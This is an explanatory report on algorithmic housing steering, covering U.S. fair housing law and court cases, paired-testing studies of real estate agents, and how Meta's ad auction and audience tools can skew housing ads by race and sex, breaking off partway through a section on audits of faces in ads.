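# Algorithmic Housing Steering: How Ads, Listing Sites and Chatbots Sort People by Neighborhood, and What Anti-Discrimination Law Asks of Them

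## Housing steering and the law against it

Housing steering means guiding home seekers toward or away from an area because of their race or another trait that anti-discrimination law protects. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids it throughout the United States. For most of the Act's history, real estate agents, landlords and their staff did the steering, and the leading court cases and detection methods focused on them. Advertising platforms, listing sites and chatbots now also guide home seekers, and they can show different neighborhoods to people of different races even when no programmer or executive intends it. This pattern is called algorithmic housing steering.

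A real estate agent can steer buyers without refusing to sell anyone a home. For example, a white couple and a Black couple with the same income, savings and budget visit the same agent in the same week and ask about the same three-bedroom house. The agent shows both couples the house, then shows the white couple four others nearby. The agent takes the Black couple to four homes in the next suburb instead, where most residents are Black, and says they would feel comfortable there. Each couple knows only its own tour, so neither sees a reason to complain.

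Repeated across many buyers, tours like these keep a region segregated. Mixed neighborhoods lose white buyers and white neighborhoods never gain Black ones, even though each household chose freely among the homes it saw. Sales records cannot distinguish steering from ordinary preference. Christensen and Timmins (2018) point out in *Sorting or Steering* that economists who model where households live have often left out discrimination because data on actual moves do not easily reveal it.

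### The statute and HUD's regulation

The word "steering" does not appear in the Fair Housing Act. Three subsections reach the practice all the same, under the U.S. Code's *Discrimination in the sale or rental of housing and other prohibited practices* heading, at 42 U.S.C. 3604:

- Subsection (a) forbids anyone to refuse to sell, rent or negotiate, or to "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a dwelling, because of a protected trait. An agent who never mentions a house to a buyer has, in practice, made it unavailable to that buyer.
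- Subsection (c) forbids notices, statements and advertisements about a sale or rental that indicate a preference or limitation based on a protected trait. It applies to what an agent says as well as to what a landlord prints.
- Subsection (d) forbids telling any person, because of a protected trait, that a dwelling is not available when it is.

The protected traits are race, color, religion, sex, disability (which the statute calls "handicap"), familial status and national origin. Familial status mainly covers households with children under 18. Congress added sex in 1974, and disability and familial status in 1988. Subsection (a) does not list disability, but subsection (f) contains a parallel ban for it.

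The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the federal agency that administers the Act, has put the practice into more concrete terms. Under 24 CFR 100.70, a section of HUD's *Discriminatory Conduct Under the Fair Housing Act* (1989), no one may restrict a person's housing choices "by word or conduct", because of a protected trait, in a way that tends to perpetuate segregated housing patterns. The same paragraph bars discouraging or obstructing choices in a community, neighborhood or development. Four examples of unlawful steering follow:

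- discouraging someone from inspecting, buying or renting a home because of that person's protected trait, or because of the traits of the people who live nearby;
- discouraging a purchase or rental by exaggerating an area's drawbacks or by failing to mention its attractions;
- telling a buyer that he or she would not be comfortable or compatible with the existing residents;
- assigning a person to a particular section of a neighborhood or a particular floor of a building.

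Under these rules, steering can depend on the race of the neighbors as well as the buyer's, so an agent who warns a white buyer away from a Black neighborhood also breaks the law. An agent may also steer by leaving things out, such as by praising the parks in one suburb without mentioning equally good parks in another, even if nothing the agent says is false or hostile.

### Gladstone and Havens: who may sue

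Victims of steering seldom know about it, so enforcement depends heavily on who else can sue. A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury caused by the defendant's conduct. The U.S. Supreme Court considered who has standing to sue over steering in *Gladstone, Realtors v. Village of Bellwood* (1979). In the fall of 1975, six testers, people who pose as home seekers to gather evidence, had visited two brokerage firms and said they wanted to buy homes in the suburbs around Bellwood, near Chicago. Their complaints alleged that the firms sent Black customers toward an integrated part of Bellwood, about 12 blocks by 13, and away from mostly white areas, while sending white customers away from the integrated part. The Court described steering as directing buyers who want "equivalent properties to different areas according to their race", a definition lawyers still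 quote.

The firms argued that only direct victims could go straight to court, and that people who never wanted a house were not victims. Seven justices disagreed, holding that Congress had opened the courts to anyone with a "distinct and palpable injury", the minimum the Constitution requires. The village itself had such an injury if the firms were depriving it of its racial balance and stability. So did the four testers who lived inside the 12-by-13-block area. They stood to lose the social and professional benefits of an integrated neighborhood, and possibly part of the value of their homes. The two testers who lived elsewhere had not shown such an injury.

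That left open whether a tester could sue simply as a tester. The U.S. Supreme Court answered unanimously in *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a case about two apartment complexes outside Richmond, Virginia. Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and R. Kent Willis, who was white, were testers for a nonprofit, Housing Opportunities Made Equal. According to the complaint, both asked about apartments on the same three days in March 1978. Each time, Coleman was told there were none and Willis was told there were vacancies. Coleman asked again in July and was told there were none, while another white tester was told the same day that there were vacancies. A week later Paul Coles, a Black man who was actually looking for an apartment, was also told that nothing was available. His claim went to trial, and the trial court found that Havens had engaged in unlawful racial steering.

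The Court assessed the other plaintiffs' claims by the harm each alleged. Coleman had received false information, and subsection (d) gives "any person" a right to the truth about available housing, so it did not matter that she expected a lie and did not want an apartment. Her tester claim still failed because she sued after the 180-day deadline. Willis had received accurate answers, so he had no claim as a tester. Both could pursue a separate claim that steering had deprived them of the benefits of an integrated community, but the Court doubted that two complexes could affect the whole Richmond area and wanted proof that Coleman and Willis lived close enough to be affected. The nonprofit could sue for damages if steering had impaired its counseling and referral work and drained its resources.

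*Havens* made testing a practical way to enforce the law, but its reasoning about testers depends on the tester having been told something false. A tester who receives a list of homes that are available, but different from those offered to a white counterpart, has not been lied to as Coleman was. In 24 CFR 100.80, HUD reads subsection (d) more broadly, so that it also covers limiting information about suitably priced homes because of a protected trait.

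### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. The trait must play some part in the decision, but the person deciding doesn't have to be hostile. Classic steering is therefore disparate treatment even when an agent sincerely believes that Black clients prefer Black neighborhoods and chooses homes for them on that basis.

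Disparate impact, also called discriminatory effect, is an unjustified, disproportionate harm to a protected group from a policy that is neutral on its face. Suppose a brokerage sends every client listings within three miles of the client's current address. The rule doesn't mention race, but in a segregated region it would send Black and white clients to different neighborhoods. Whether the rule is unlawful depends on a burden-shifting test that weighs the harm against the reasons for the rule and the alternatives to it.

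Whether steering can also be proved by its effects alone came into dispute in 2026. On April 24, Craig Trainor, then HUD's assistant secretary for fair housing, told the housing industry in *AS Trainor's DCL on Neighborhood Crime Data and School Quality* (Trainor, 2026) that steering requires unequal treatment and discriminatory intent. The letter responded to a growing practice among agents and listing sites of withholding neighborhood information. Realtor.com, Redfin and Trulia had all declined to show neighborhood crime data, and trade guidance advised against discussing schools or safety. Trainor wrote that agents may share such facts with all clients on equal terms. The letter cites *Village of Bellwood v. Dwivedi*, a 1990 appeals court decision in which the court reasoned that a broker who pushes customers of every race toward the same neighborhood is not steering, because the broker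 does not treat the races differently.

In its *FAQs on steering crime and schools*, the National Association of Realtors accepts that buyers should have information about crime and schools, but warns that some courts have treated racially coded remarks on these subjects as evidence of discriminatory intent. It advises agents to give every client the same kind of facts and to leave out personal opinion.

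Trainor's reading on intent has some support in HUD's regulation, where each of the four steering examples requires conduct "because of" a protected trait. But it is hard to reconcile with 24 CFR 100.5(b), another paragraph of the same regulation. The version in force on July 10, 2026 still provided that a discriminatory effect may establish the kinds of unlawful conduct the regulation illustrates, including steering, even without discriminatory intent. HUD has issued three final rules on discriminatory effects since 2013. In January 2026 it proposed to remove the current one and leave the matter to the courts, and a supplementary notice from HUD (2026) shows that the removal was still only a proposal in August. Removing the rule would not change the statute, which courts would still have to interpret. The dispute over intent often makes little practical difference for human agents, since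 the usual complaint against them is unequal treatment, but it may decide a case about software that never receives a user's race as an input.

### How paired testing works

Since each home seeker sees only one side of the transaction, investigators have to create the other side. Paired testing does this by sending two matched people, who differ only in a protected trait, to the same provider and comparing what each one is offered. HUD has sponsored four large studies of this kind, in 1977, 1989, 2000 and 2012. The most recent ran in 28 metropolitan areas, with the Urban Institute, a research organization, conducting the tests. Christensen and Timmins describe its design for home buyers, which went roughly as follows:

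1. The researchers drew a random sample of ZIP codes in each area, giving more weight to those with more home mortgages. They collected advertised listings there from several large real estate websites, removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, and assigned the rest at random to groups of testers.
2. They paired a white tester with an African American, Hispanic or Asian tester of the same sex and similar age.
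3. Each pair received matching profiles covering income, assets, debts, family, employment and housing preferences. Both testers were clearly able to afford the home. Where the profiles differed, the minority tester had slightly better qualifications, so that weaker finances could not explain worse treatment.
4. The two testers visited the same real estate office separately, in random order, and asked about the same listing. They said nothing about their preferences beyond what the listing itself implied.
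5. Each tester documented the visit, including whether the advertised home was available and which other homes the agent recommended.
6. The researchers compared the two records within each pair and then averaged the differences over all the pairs.

Averaging over many pairs matters because one pair proves little. An agent may be in a hurry in the afternoon, or a house may sell between two visits. With random ordering and enough pairs, such accidents tend to cancel out, and a consistent gap between the groups suggests that race is the cause.

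The method has known weaknesses. Two testers are never identical in everything but race, and they know what the study is about, which can affect how they behave. Researchers can avoid both problems with a correspondence study, in which they send inquiries from invented applicants by mail or online, but that removes the face-to-face meeting where much steering happens. HUD's tests also stop at the first contact with an agent, so they miss discrimination in mortgage lending or at the closing of a sale. Christensen and Timmins report general agreement that the direct results therefore give a lower bound on discrimination.

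### What the tests of human agents found

Turner and colleagues' original 2013 report on the 2012 study found that the most blatant forms of discrimination had become rare. Minority buyers could get an appointment as easily as white buyers. Agents showed African American testers about half a home fewer per search than they showed the testers' white partners. Steering persisted in a milder form. Agents recommended homes to African American testers in census tracts where the white share of households was, on average, 1.8 percentage points lower than in the tracts their white partners saw. The report found no significant steering toward poorer neighborhoods.

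Christensen and Timmins reanalyzed the same tests, which involved 2,260 testers and 21,904 recommended homes. A third of the sets of recommended homes fell inside a single census tract. Comparing tracts cannot detect any difference in those searches, even if the agent sent the two testers to opposite ends of the tract. The economists therefore used census block groups, which are subdivisions of tracts, and compared individual homes instead of averages for each test. The gap in the white share of households grew to about 4 percentage points. When they repeated the calculation at tract level, the gap was 2.8 points, statistically indistinguishable from the original 1.8, so much of the increase came from the finer measurement.

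They then linked each address to data on schools, crime and pollution. The table gives the results for African American testers, for whom the differences were most consistent.

| Feature of the recommended homes | White testers' average | Difference for African American testers |
|---|---|---|
| White households in the block group | 70% | about 4 points lower |
| Elementary school test scores, relative to the national average | 53 points above | 6.2 points lower |
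| Middle school test scores, relative to the national average | 14 points above | 7.8 points lower |
| Households with a college graduate | 53% | 3.4 points lower |
| Recent assaults in the neighborhood | 80 | 24 more |
| Superfund sites (heavily polluted land on a federal cleanup list) within 5 km | 0.36 | 0.13 more |

In this analysis, the disadvantage for minority testers was in where the homes were. Agents did not show them significantly fewer homes, and the economists found no strong evidence that the homes differed in price. The gap in neighborhood racial composition came mainly from agents guiding African American testers away from high-income white neighborhoods. Agents were more likely to recommend homes in low-income white neighborhoods to Hispanic and Asian testers than to their white partners. Hispanic testers saw homes in poorer areas, and Asian testers saw homes nearer to pollution,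 but agents did not steer either group toward neighborhoods of its own ethnicity.

Many of the gaps were also wider for minority testers who asked about a home in a white neighborhood. This is hard to explain if agents were only following their clients' wishes, since the advertised home was the agent's best evidence of those wishes.

These figures are averages. The school ratings and assault counts are weaker data than the rest because they date from December 2017, five years after the tests, and were available for only about half of the homes. The results apply to well-qualified buyers who begin with an advertised listing, and they do not show what an individual agent was thinking. But the comparison within pairs rules out the usual alternative explanation, that minority buyers had less money or asked for something different. A 4-point difference in the make-up of a neighborhood is far too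 small for one buyer to notice, and measuring it took thousands of recommendations.

### Where software takes over from the agent

In the 2012 study, the search began with a listing from a website, and the agent handled the rest. Home seekers today may encounter software at three points where an agent used to decide what to show or tell them.

Steering can occur first in advertising, where an automated system may choose who sees an ad. HUD's advertising regulation, 24 CFR 100.75, already covers selecting media or locations that deny part of the market information about housing because of a protected trait. Listing sites then rank homes, putting some at the top of the screen and others many pages down, much as an agent decides which homes to show and which to leave out. Finally, when a person asks a chatbot where to live, it suggests and describes some places and leaves out others, the kind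 of conduct that 24 CFR 100.70 addresses when it comes from an agent.

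## How an ad auction decides who sees a housing ad

On Facebook and Instagram, the advertiser chooses who may see a housing ad (ad targeting), and the platform chooses which of those people actually see it (ad delivery). An advertiser can target a balanced audience and still reach a skewed one. An audience is skewed if its demographic make-up differs from that of a stated comparison audience, which here is everyone the advertiser targeted. The skew arises because the platform holds an auction each time it has space for an ad on someone's screen, and the same ad may win more often for some groups than for others.

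Meta owns both services. Google runs a comparable auction for display ads on other websites. It ranks ads by bids, campaign goals and a quality score, according to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*.

### What the advertiser chooses

Suppose a property manager wants to fill a new apartment building. The manager uploads a photo, a headline, some text and a link, and must declare that the ad is for housing. That declaration removes most of the targeting options. Under Meta's *Special Ad Categories* rules, as updated on May 21, 2026, a housing ad in the United States must be open to all genders and normally to everyone aged 18 and over. The manager can pick a city, an address or a point on the map, but the area must extend at least 15 miles around it. The manager may not target by zip code or exclude locations. The manager may choose interests only from a list approved by Meta,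 and may not target by behavior or demographics.

The manager also sets a budget and an optimization goal, two of the main settings in Meta's *Bidding* guide. The goal is the result Meta should pursue when it delivers the ad, such as views, clicks on the link or completed inquiries. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Meta generally bids on the advertiser's behalf, based on the budget, and does not report the individual bids. The manager therefore does not usually set a price for each person.

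### How the auction ranks ads

When a user scrolls toward an ad slot, Meta's system gathers the ads whose target audience includes that user, gives each a score and shows the one with the highest. Imana and colleagues write the score as follows:

*Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score*

Instagram explains the three parts on a help page for users:

- The advertiser bid is the amount offered for the result the advertiser wants, for example $2 for a click.
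- The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this particular user will take the desired action. Machine-learning models produce the estimate and may draw on the user's activity both on and off Meta's services.
- The ad quality score reflects feedback from people who viewed or hid the ad, along with signs of low quality such as sensational language or too much text in the image.

Multiplying the bid by the estimated action rate converts a price per action into a value per view. If the bid is $2 per click and the user has a 1% chance of clicking, one view is worth 2 cents. Even if Meta bids the same amount for every user, the estimated action rate varies by user, so an ad can win the auction for one user and lose to the same rival for another. The quality score may vary too. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in *United States of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2022) that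 the score includes a component personalized to the user.

The ad with the highest score is not always shown. The platform may hold it back to spread the advertiser's budget over the day, or to avoid showing someone two of that advertiser's ads in quick succession, as Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) explain in *Discrimination through optimization*.

Meta's models update these estimates as people view, hide or click on the ad, and get better at predicting who will respond. Advertisers call the early part of a campaign the learning phase. The marketing blog post *Is the Learning Phase 10 or 50 Events?* by Jon Loomer gives Meta's official threshold for completing this phase as 50 of the desired actions within seven days.

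### Competition, prediction and content

Some users cost more to reach because more advertisers want them. A clothing store that bids heavily for young women raises the price of showing them an apartment ad, even though the store has no interest in housing. Ali and colleagues tested this by running one ad with the same targeting at daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high budgets. This is consistent with women costing more to reach, since a small budget would then reach mostly the cheaper users.

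Predicted relevance can skew an audience even when everyone costs the same to reach. The estimated action rate is based on past behavior, so if members of one group have clicked less often on similar ads, the model will tend to give lower estimates to people who resemble them. The difference in clicks may reflect what people want, but it may also reflect their incomes or which ads the platform showed them before.

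An ad's content affects who sees it because the model makes its prediction for a particular ad. In the 2019 tests, a bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was over 75% men, while a cosmetics ad with the same budget and targeting reached one that was over 90% women. Most of the difference came from the image. When the researchers swapped the two images partway through a run, the gender split reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often men or women clicked.

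To test whether software was classifying the images, Ali and colleagues made pictures 98% transparent, so that users saw only a white square. When the ads were targeted at all U.S. adults, the audience was about 58% men for hidden images of stereotypically male interest and 44% men for those of stereotypically female interest. Viewers could not have caused that gap, since the ads looked identical to them. The tests are from 2019, and Meta has since changed how it delivers housing ads, but they are strong evidence that automatic image classification can skew an audience before anyone clicks. Housing ads often show people, whose apparent race can affect who receives the ad.

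The manager's settings also affect who sees the ad. A larger budget lets Meta bid enough to win more expensive users, and a higher bid can offset a low estimated action rate. The optimization goal determines which behavior the model predicts, and people who click on apartment photos may differ from people who fill in an inquiry form. If the manager asks only for views, predicted clicks should matter much less, but other advertisers still compete for the same users, and the ad's content can still affect who sees it. The transparent-image test aimed to reach as many people as possible, and its audiences still differed.

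### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The manager targets everyone in Group A and Group B, which contain 100,000 people each, and each person has one ad slot that day. Meta bids $2.00 for a click, and the budget covers every view the ad wins. The estimated action rate is 1.1% for everyone in Group A and 1.0% for everyone in Group B, and ad quality adds 0.5 cents for both groups. The total value of a view is therefore 200 × 0.011 + 0.5 = 2.7 cents in Group A and 200 × 0.010 + 0.5 = 2.5 cents in Group B.

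The ad appears only if its total value beats that of the best rival ad for the slot. Suppose the best rival's total value is spread evenly between 2 and 3 cents in both groups. The manager's ad then wins 70% of the auctions in Group A and 50% of those in Group B. Of its 120,000 views, 58% go to Group A and 42% to Group B. A difference of 0.1 percentage points in predicted click rate has moved the audience 8 points from an even split.

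The table shows what happens when one or two of the settings change.

| Setting | Total value in A and B (cents) | Views in Group A | Views in Group B | Audience split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: $2.00 per click | 2.70 and 2.50 | 70,000 | 50,000 | 58–42 |
| Smaller budget: $1.70 per click | 2.37 and 2.20 | 37,000 | 20,000 | 65–35 |
| Larger budget: $2.60 per click | 3.36 and 3.10 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50–50 |
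| Goal of views: 2 cents per view | 2.50 and 2.50 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50–50 |
| $2.00 per click, predicted clicks 1.0% in both groups, rivals in Group B worth 0.1 cents more | 2.50 and 2.50 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 56–44 |

The smaller budget makes the skew worse because the ad wins only against weak rivals, where a small difference in score matters more. The larger budget removes the skew because the ad beats every rival in both groups. In the last row, a 4% difference in the average rival's score skews the audience even though the platform expects both groups to respond equally.

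The size of these effects depends on how closely the rival scores are bunched. If they ran from 0 to 5 cents, the split in the starting case would be only 52–48. The example shows how a small gap can grow, but it cannot be used to estimate the skew in practice because outsiders cannot see the real distribution. The example also leaves out the bid correction Meta had introduced for U.S. housing ads by 2023.

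Early clicks can make a mistaken estimate persist. If Meta bid only $1.40, the total value would be 2.04 cents in Group A and 1.90 cents in Group B. The ad would win 4,000 views in Group A and none in Group B. If the 1.0% estimate for Group B had been too low, this campaign would never produce the clicks needed to correct it.

The U.S. Department of Justice made the same argument about Meta's historical data. Until 2019, housing advertisers on Facebook could exclude users by categories such as "multicultural affinity", and the excluded users had no chance to click. The complaint alleged that Meta's models still had access to that data, so they would probably underestimate those users' interest in housing even after the categories were gone. The case settled without a trial on these claims.

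### Why removing race does not remove the skew

The auction formula contains no term for race, but the prediction model can still reproduce group differences through proxies, which are variables that carry information about a protected trait. Suppose that in the example above, 80% of Group A and 20% of Group B follow a certain radio station's page, and that following the page has no effect of its own on clicking. A model given only data on who follows the page would estimate a click rate of 1.08% for followers and 1.02% for everyone else. Its average estimate would be 1.068% for Group A and 1.032% for Group B. The page data alone reproduces 36% of the original gap, and a model with hundreds of such signals could reproduce nearly all of it.

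According to the complaint, Meta's data included membership in Facebook groups such as "Single Black Mothers", the skin tone users picked for their cartoon avatars, the places they visited offline, and similar information about their friends. The U.S. Department of Justice also alleged that Facebook employees had acknowledged in 2018 that deleting protected traits from the inputs would not be enough.

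In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) describe user embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize each person's behavior. They trained the embeddings on ad clicks, without using protected traits or anything derived directly from them. Meta's corrective software uses a person's embedding and the ad's current skew to decide whether to raise the bid for that person. In live tests, this shifted the estimated racial mix of audiences toward that of the people targeted, which it could not have done unless the embeddings still carried information about race.

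Removing race from the platform's model also doesn't change what other advertisers bid. If they pay more to reach one group, reaching that group still costs the landlord more.

### Lookalike and Special Ad Audiences

Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool gave researchers an unusual chance to measure the effect of deleting such inputs. An advertiser supplied a source list, such as its existing customers, and Facebook found other users who shared "common qualities" with them. A landlord who supplied a list of mostly white tenants could end up advertising mostly to white people without mentioning race.

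The National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Facebook in 2018, and the parties settled in March 2019. For housing, employment and credit ads, Facebook replaced the tool with Special Ad Audiences, which worked the same way but did not use age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, zip code or the "interested in" field of a user's profile.

Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, compared the two tools. They built source lists from public voter records, gave the same lists to both tools and ran the same ads to the resulting audiences. When the source list was all women, 96.1% of the people the ad reached were women with the old tool and 91.2% with the new one. The two tools' results were similarly close for lists drawn from a single age group.

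Facebook does not report race, so the researchers used a different method to measure it. They gave each tool a list of 10,000 Black voters from North Carolina, then used Facebook's audience-size estimates to calculate how many people on much larger lists of Black and white voters were in the new audience. The Special Ad Audience included about 62% of the large Black list and 12% of the large white list, compared with 61% and 16% for the old tool. When the starting list was 10,000 white voters, the Special Ad Audience included about 36% of the large white list and 10% of the large Black list.

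Sapiezynski and colleagues call the racial results suggestive because most members of these audiences were not on the voter lists, so their race is unknown. The pattern held when they repeated the test with 20 separate source lists for each race, though it was slightly weaker in the new tool. They did not think Facebook had built the tool incorrectly. It was meant to find people who behaved like those on the list, and when a list is nearly all of one race, some of the behavior its members share will be more common in that race.

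When Meta settled the federal case in June 2022, it agreed to drop Special Ad Audiences for housing ads, and it chose to drop them for employment and credit ads too. Advertisers could no longer create these audiences in Meta's main ad tool from August 25, and starting October 12, Meta paused the remaining ads that used them (Cormican, 2022, *Updating Special Ad Audiences for housing, employment, credit advertisers*). Lookalike audiences are also unavailable for housing ads today.

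These limits push housing advertisers toward what Meta's *Audiences Overview* calls broad targeting, where they set a few basic restrictions and rely on the delivery system to find "the best people" for the ad. Who sees the ad then depends more on the estimated action rate, which also uses past behavior to identify likely customers. The 2019 settlement had not required Facebook to change that part of the system.

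## What audits of housing ad delivery have found

Meta does not let outsiders inspect the software that delivers its ads, so researchers test it by buying two or more ads that have the same targeting, budget and schedule but differ in one feature. They then compare the audiences in Meta's delivery reports. The method resembles paired testing, with ads in place of home seekers.

Of the audits below, only the 2019 experiments by Ali and colleagues included housing ads. The others used ads for jobs, colleges, a career guide and a government website. They are relevant to housing because they use stricter comparisons or test features that housing ads share, such as pictures of people.

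### How paired ads isolate the platform's part

To tell whether a platform treats ads differently, an auditor has to compare two ads run at the same time with the same budget and target audience. The racial makeup of a single ad's viewers is not enough. An ad with a racially balanced target audience may reach viewers who are 60% Black because fewer white users were online that day, or because other advertisers were paying more to reach them. Those conditions would affect the second ad too. If its viewers are also 60% Black, the auditor has no evidence that the platform treated the two ads differently, but if they are 45% Black, something about the ads made the difference.

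Skew in these audits therefore means a gap between the audiences of two ads. The auditor subtracts one group's share of the second audience from its share of the first, then tests whether chance could explain the result:

*Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))*

Here s₁ and s₂ are the group's shares of the two audiences, s is its share of both audiences combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the audience sizes. A gap is statistically significant by the usual standard if Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If 450 people see each ad and the shares are near 50%, the gap has to be at least about 6.5 percentage points to be significant.

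Pairing does not completely remove the effect of competition. In the invented auction from the previous section, with two groups of equal size, the best rival's score might run from 2 to 3 cents in Group A and from 2.1 to 3.1 cents in Group B. An ad that scores 2.9 cents for everyone would then win 90% of the auctions in Group A and 80% in Group B, so 53% of its views would go to Group A. A less appealing ad that scores 2.3 cents for everyone would win 30% and 20%, so 60% of its views would go to Group A. Group A's share differs by 7 points between the two ads, even though the platform predicts equal interest from both groups. Automatic bidding may offset part of this difference by bidding more per click for the less appealing ad, but outsiders cannot see the bids.

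### Using location to infer race

Facebook tells advertisers the sex, age and location of the people who saw an ad, but not their race. Ali and colleagues inferred race using North Carolina's public voter file, which lists names, addresses and the race each voter reported. They divided the state's largest television markets into two sets. Their first target list contained 400,000 white voters from one set, which included Raleigh–Durham, and 400,000 Black voters from the other, which included Charlotte. Only people on the list could see the ad, so the researchers counted views in Raleigh as views by white people and views in Charlotte as views by Black people.

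A second list reversed the two races. Without it, a taste common to everyone in Charlotte could look like a taste of Black users.

About 10% of views came from outside the chosen markets, probably because people were traveling, had moved or had outdated records, so the researchers could not infer race for those views. The method also assigns the wrong race to a Raleigh voter who sees the ad in Charlotte. Random errors of this kind make skew look smaller than it is. If they affected 5% of viewers of each race, a true gap of 22 points between two ads would appear as about 20. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, reduced the problem by using Florida and North Carolina as the two regions, and less than 1% of their views fell outside those states.

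The audits also cover only registered voters whom the voter files record as Black or white, and Facebook can match only some of them to accounts. They leave out Hispanic and Asian users, although the 2012 study of human agents found that steering took a different form for each group.

Few states publish voters' race, so auditors elsewhere may have to estimate it from surnames and addresses, commonly with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2025), in *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, applied BISG to 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race they knew, and assigned each person a race if its estimated probability passed 50%. About 47% of the people labeled Black were white, and about 14% of those labeled white were Black.

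Under their model, such errors cannot make a gap appear between two ads if the platform treats both groups alike, but they make a real gap look smaller. At the North Carolina error rates, a true gap of 6.5 points would appear as about 2 points. The researchers propose a correction that uses known error rates to estimate how many people of each race saw an ad. In simulations, it detected skew that did not show up in the uncorrected figures.

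### Budget, words and images in 2019

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads, which Facebook users saw millions of times. Their results describe Facebook as it was by early 2019, before Meta began to correct how it delivered housing ads.

In the budget experiment described earlier, the share of women in the audience tended to rise with the budget. The researchers ran several copies of the ad at each of six budgets and found a correlation of −0.88 between budget and the share of men, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They repeated the test with lists of randomly generated phone numbers, each of which Facebook matched to about 220,000 users. The correlation was −0.73, so the effect did not depend on one particular audience.

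To find out which part of an ad mattered most, the researchers reduced the bodybuilding and cosmetics ads to a web link and a blank image. The audience was 48% men for the bodybuilding ad and 40% for the cosmetics ad, perhaps because Facebook took account of the linked sites. Restoring the text and headline changed little, while restoring the image produced the extreme split reported earlier. Text had some effect when it conflicted with the image. A bodybuilding image with cosmetics text reached nearly equal numbers of men and women, although a cosmetics image with bodybuilding text still went mainly to women.

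The researchers then tested race with ads for lists of the year's best albums. The audience was an estimated 45% white for a general list, 80% white for country music and 13% white for hip-hop. They also advertised 11 kinds of jobs, using five images for each. Ads for lumber jobs reached audiences over 90% male and over 70% white, while ads for janitors reached audiences over 65% female and over 75% Black. The music and job ads went to a single voter list with no reversed copy, so regional differences may account for part of the racial gaps.

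### The housing ads

The housing test did use both lists. Ali and colleagues created ads for four kinds of property: cheap and luxury homes to buy, and cheap and luxury rentals. The wording and photo implied the price. Each ad linked to North Carolina listings on a real housing site and ran for 12 hours, with clicks as the goal. A fifth ad, for comparison, had generic text and linked to Google's home page.

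Among ads with the same target audiences, budget and schedule, those for cheap homes to buy reached an audience that was an estimated 49% white, compared with 27% for luxury rentals. The researchers found little difference by gender.

A comparison ad unrelated to housing also had an audience that was about 72% Black, so this result doesn't show that Facebook was steering luxury rentals to Black users. Compared with that ad, the luxury rental ad reached a typical audience, and the ad for cheap homes to buy reached an unusually white one.

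The experiment is good evidence that housing ads could reach racially different audiences without the advertiser choosing this, but much weaker evidence about how large or common the problem was. The researchers ran only four kinds of ad, which differed in price, wording, photo and whether the home was for sale or rent, so they could not tell which feature caused the racial differences between audiences.

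The ads also varied the type of home, not the neighborhood, so they were not a direct test of steering. If the homes for sale and the rentals were in different areas, uneven delivery would tend to guide people of different races to different places, but nobody measured whether this happened.

### Closer matches: job and college ads

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) paired ads for similar jobs at companies whose workforces differ by sex. This answered a possible defense of the platform, that ads for lumberjack and janitor jobs should reach different people because the jobs call for different workers. U.S. employment law lets advertisers take genuine job qualifications into account. The researchers advertised for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and at Instacart, where more than half were women.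 They also paired software engineering jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales jobs at a car dealer and a jeweler.

The researchers ran each pair of ads on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021, using three audiences and spending close to $5,000 in all. On Facebook, the gap between the two ads' audiences was statistically significant in all nine trials and matched the difference between the workforces. The gaps narrowed when the researchers asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead of seeking applications. But at least two of the three trials for each kind of job still showed a gap, so the choice of goal explains only part of the skew.

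On LinkedIn, the researchers found a statistically significant gap in one of nine trials, and it ran opposite to the direction they expected. This is limited evidence of even delivery, because LinkedIn does not report viewers' sex. The researchers inferred it from viewers' counties, and 31% to 43% of views in one set of ads had no county attached. Among the views they could classify in that set, women made up 49% for Domino's and 54% for Instacart. That gap was in the expected direction, but with about 450 classified views per ad, it could have been due to chance.

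*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) later applied the same idea to race, pairing for-profit colleges that enroll many Black students with public colleges that enroll few. All the colleges offered online degrees, and most admitted at least half of their applicants. The ads ran on Meta between April 2023 and April 2024, each with a $50 budget and a target list of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters.

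When the ads used neutral pictures of campuses or logos, the for-profit college's ad reached a larger share of Black users than the public college's ad in all six trials, and the gap was significant in five. The researchers then used pictures from the colleges' own advertising, which tended to show Black students at for-profit colleges and white students at public ones. The gap grew from 7 points to 11 in one pair.

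By then Meta had a system to reduce skew in housing ads, but it did not cover education ads. The results therefore show that Meta's ordinary delivery process could still produce racial skew in 2023 and 2024, but not how housing ads were delivered under the new system. In a separate 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues found that the system reduces skew but raises the cost of reaching each person.

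In a housing audit on this model, an auditor would advertise two apartment buildings with the same rents and floor plans, one in a mostly Black neighborhood and one in a mostly white one. That test would come closest to measuring steering in ad delivery, but none of these researchers ran it.

### The faces in an ad

Landlords and developers often put smiling residents in their ads. Kaplan and colleagues tested how pictures of people affect who sees an ad, although their ads promoted a career guide and jobs, not housing. In the first campaign, which cost $388 and reached about 24,000 people, they ran the same ad for the guide with each of 100 stock photos of Black and white men, women and children of various ages. Ads with Black faces reached audiences that were 73.8% Black on average, compared with 56.3% for ads with white faces.

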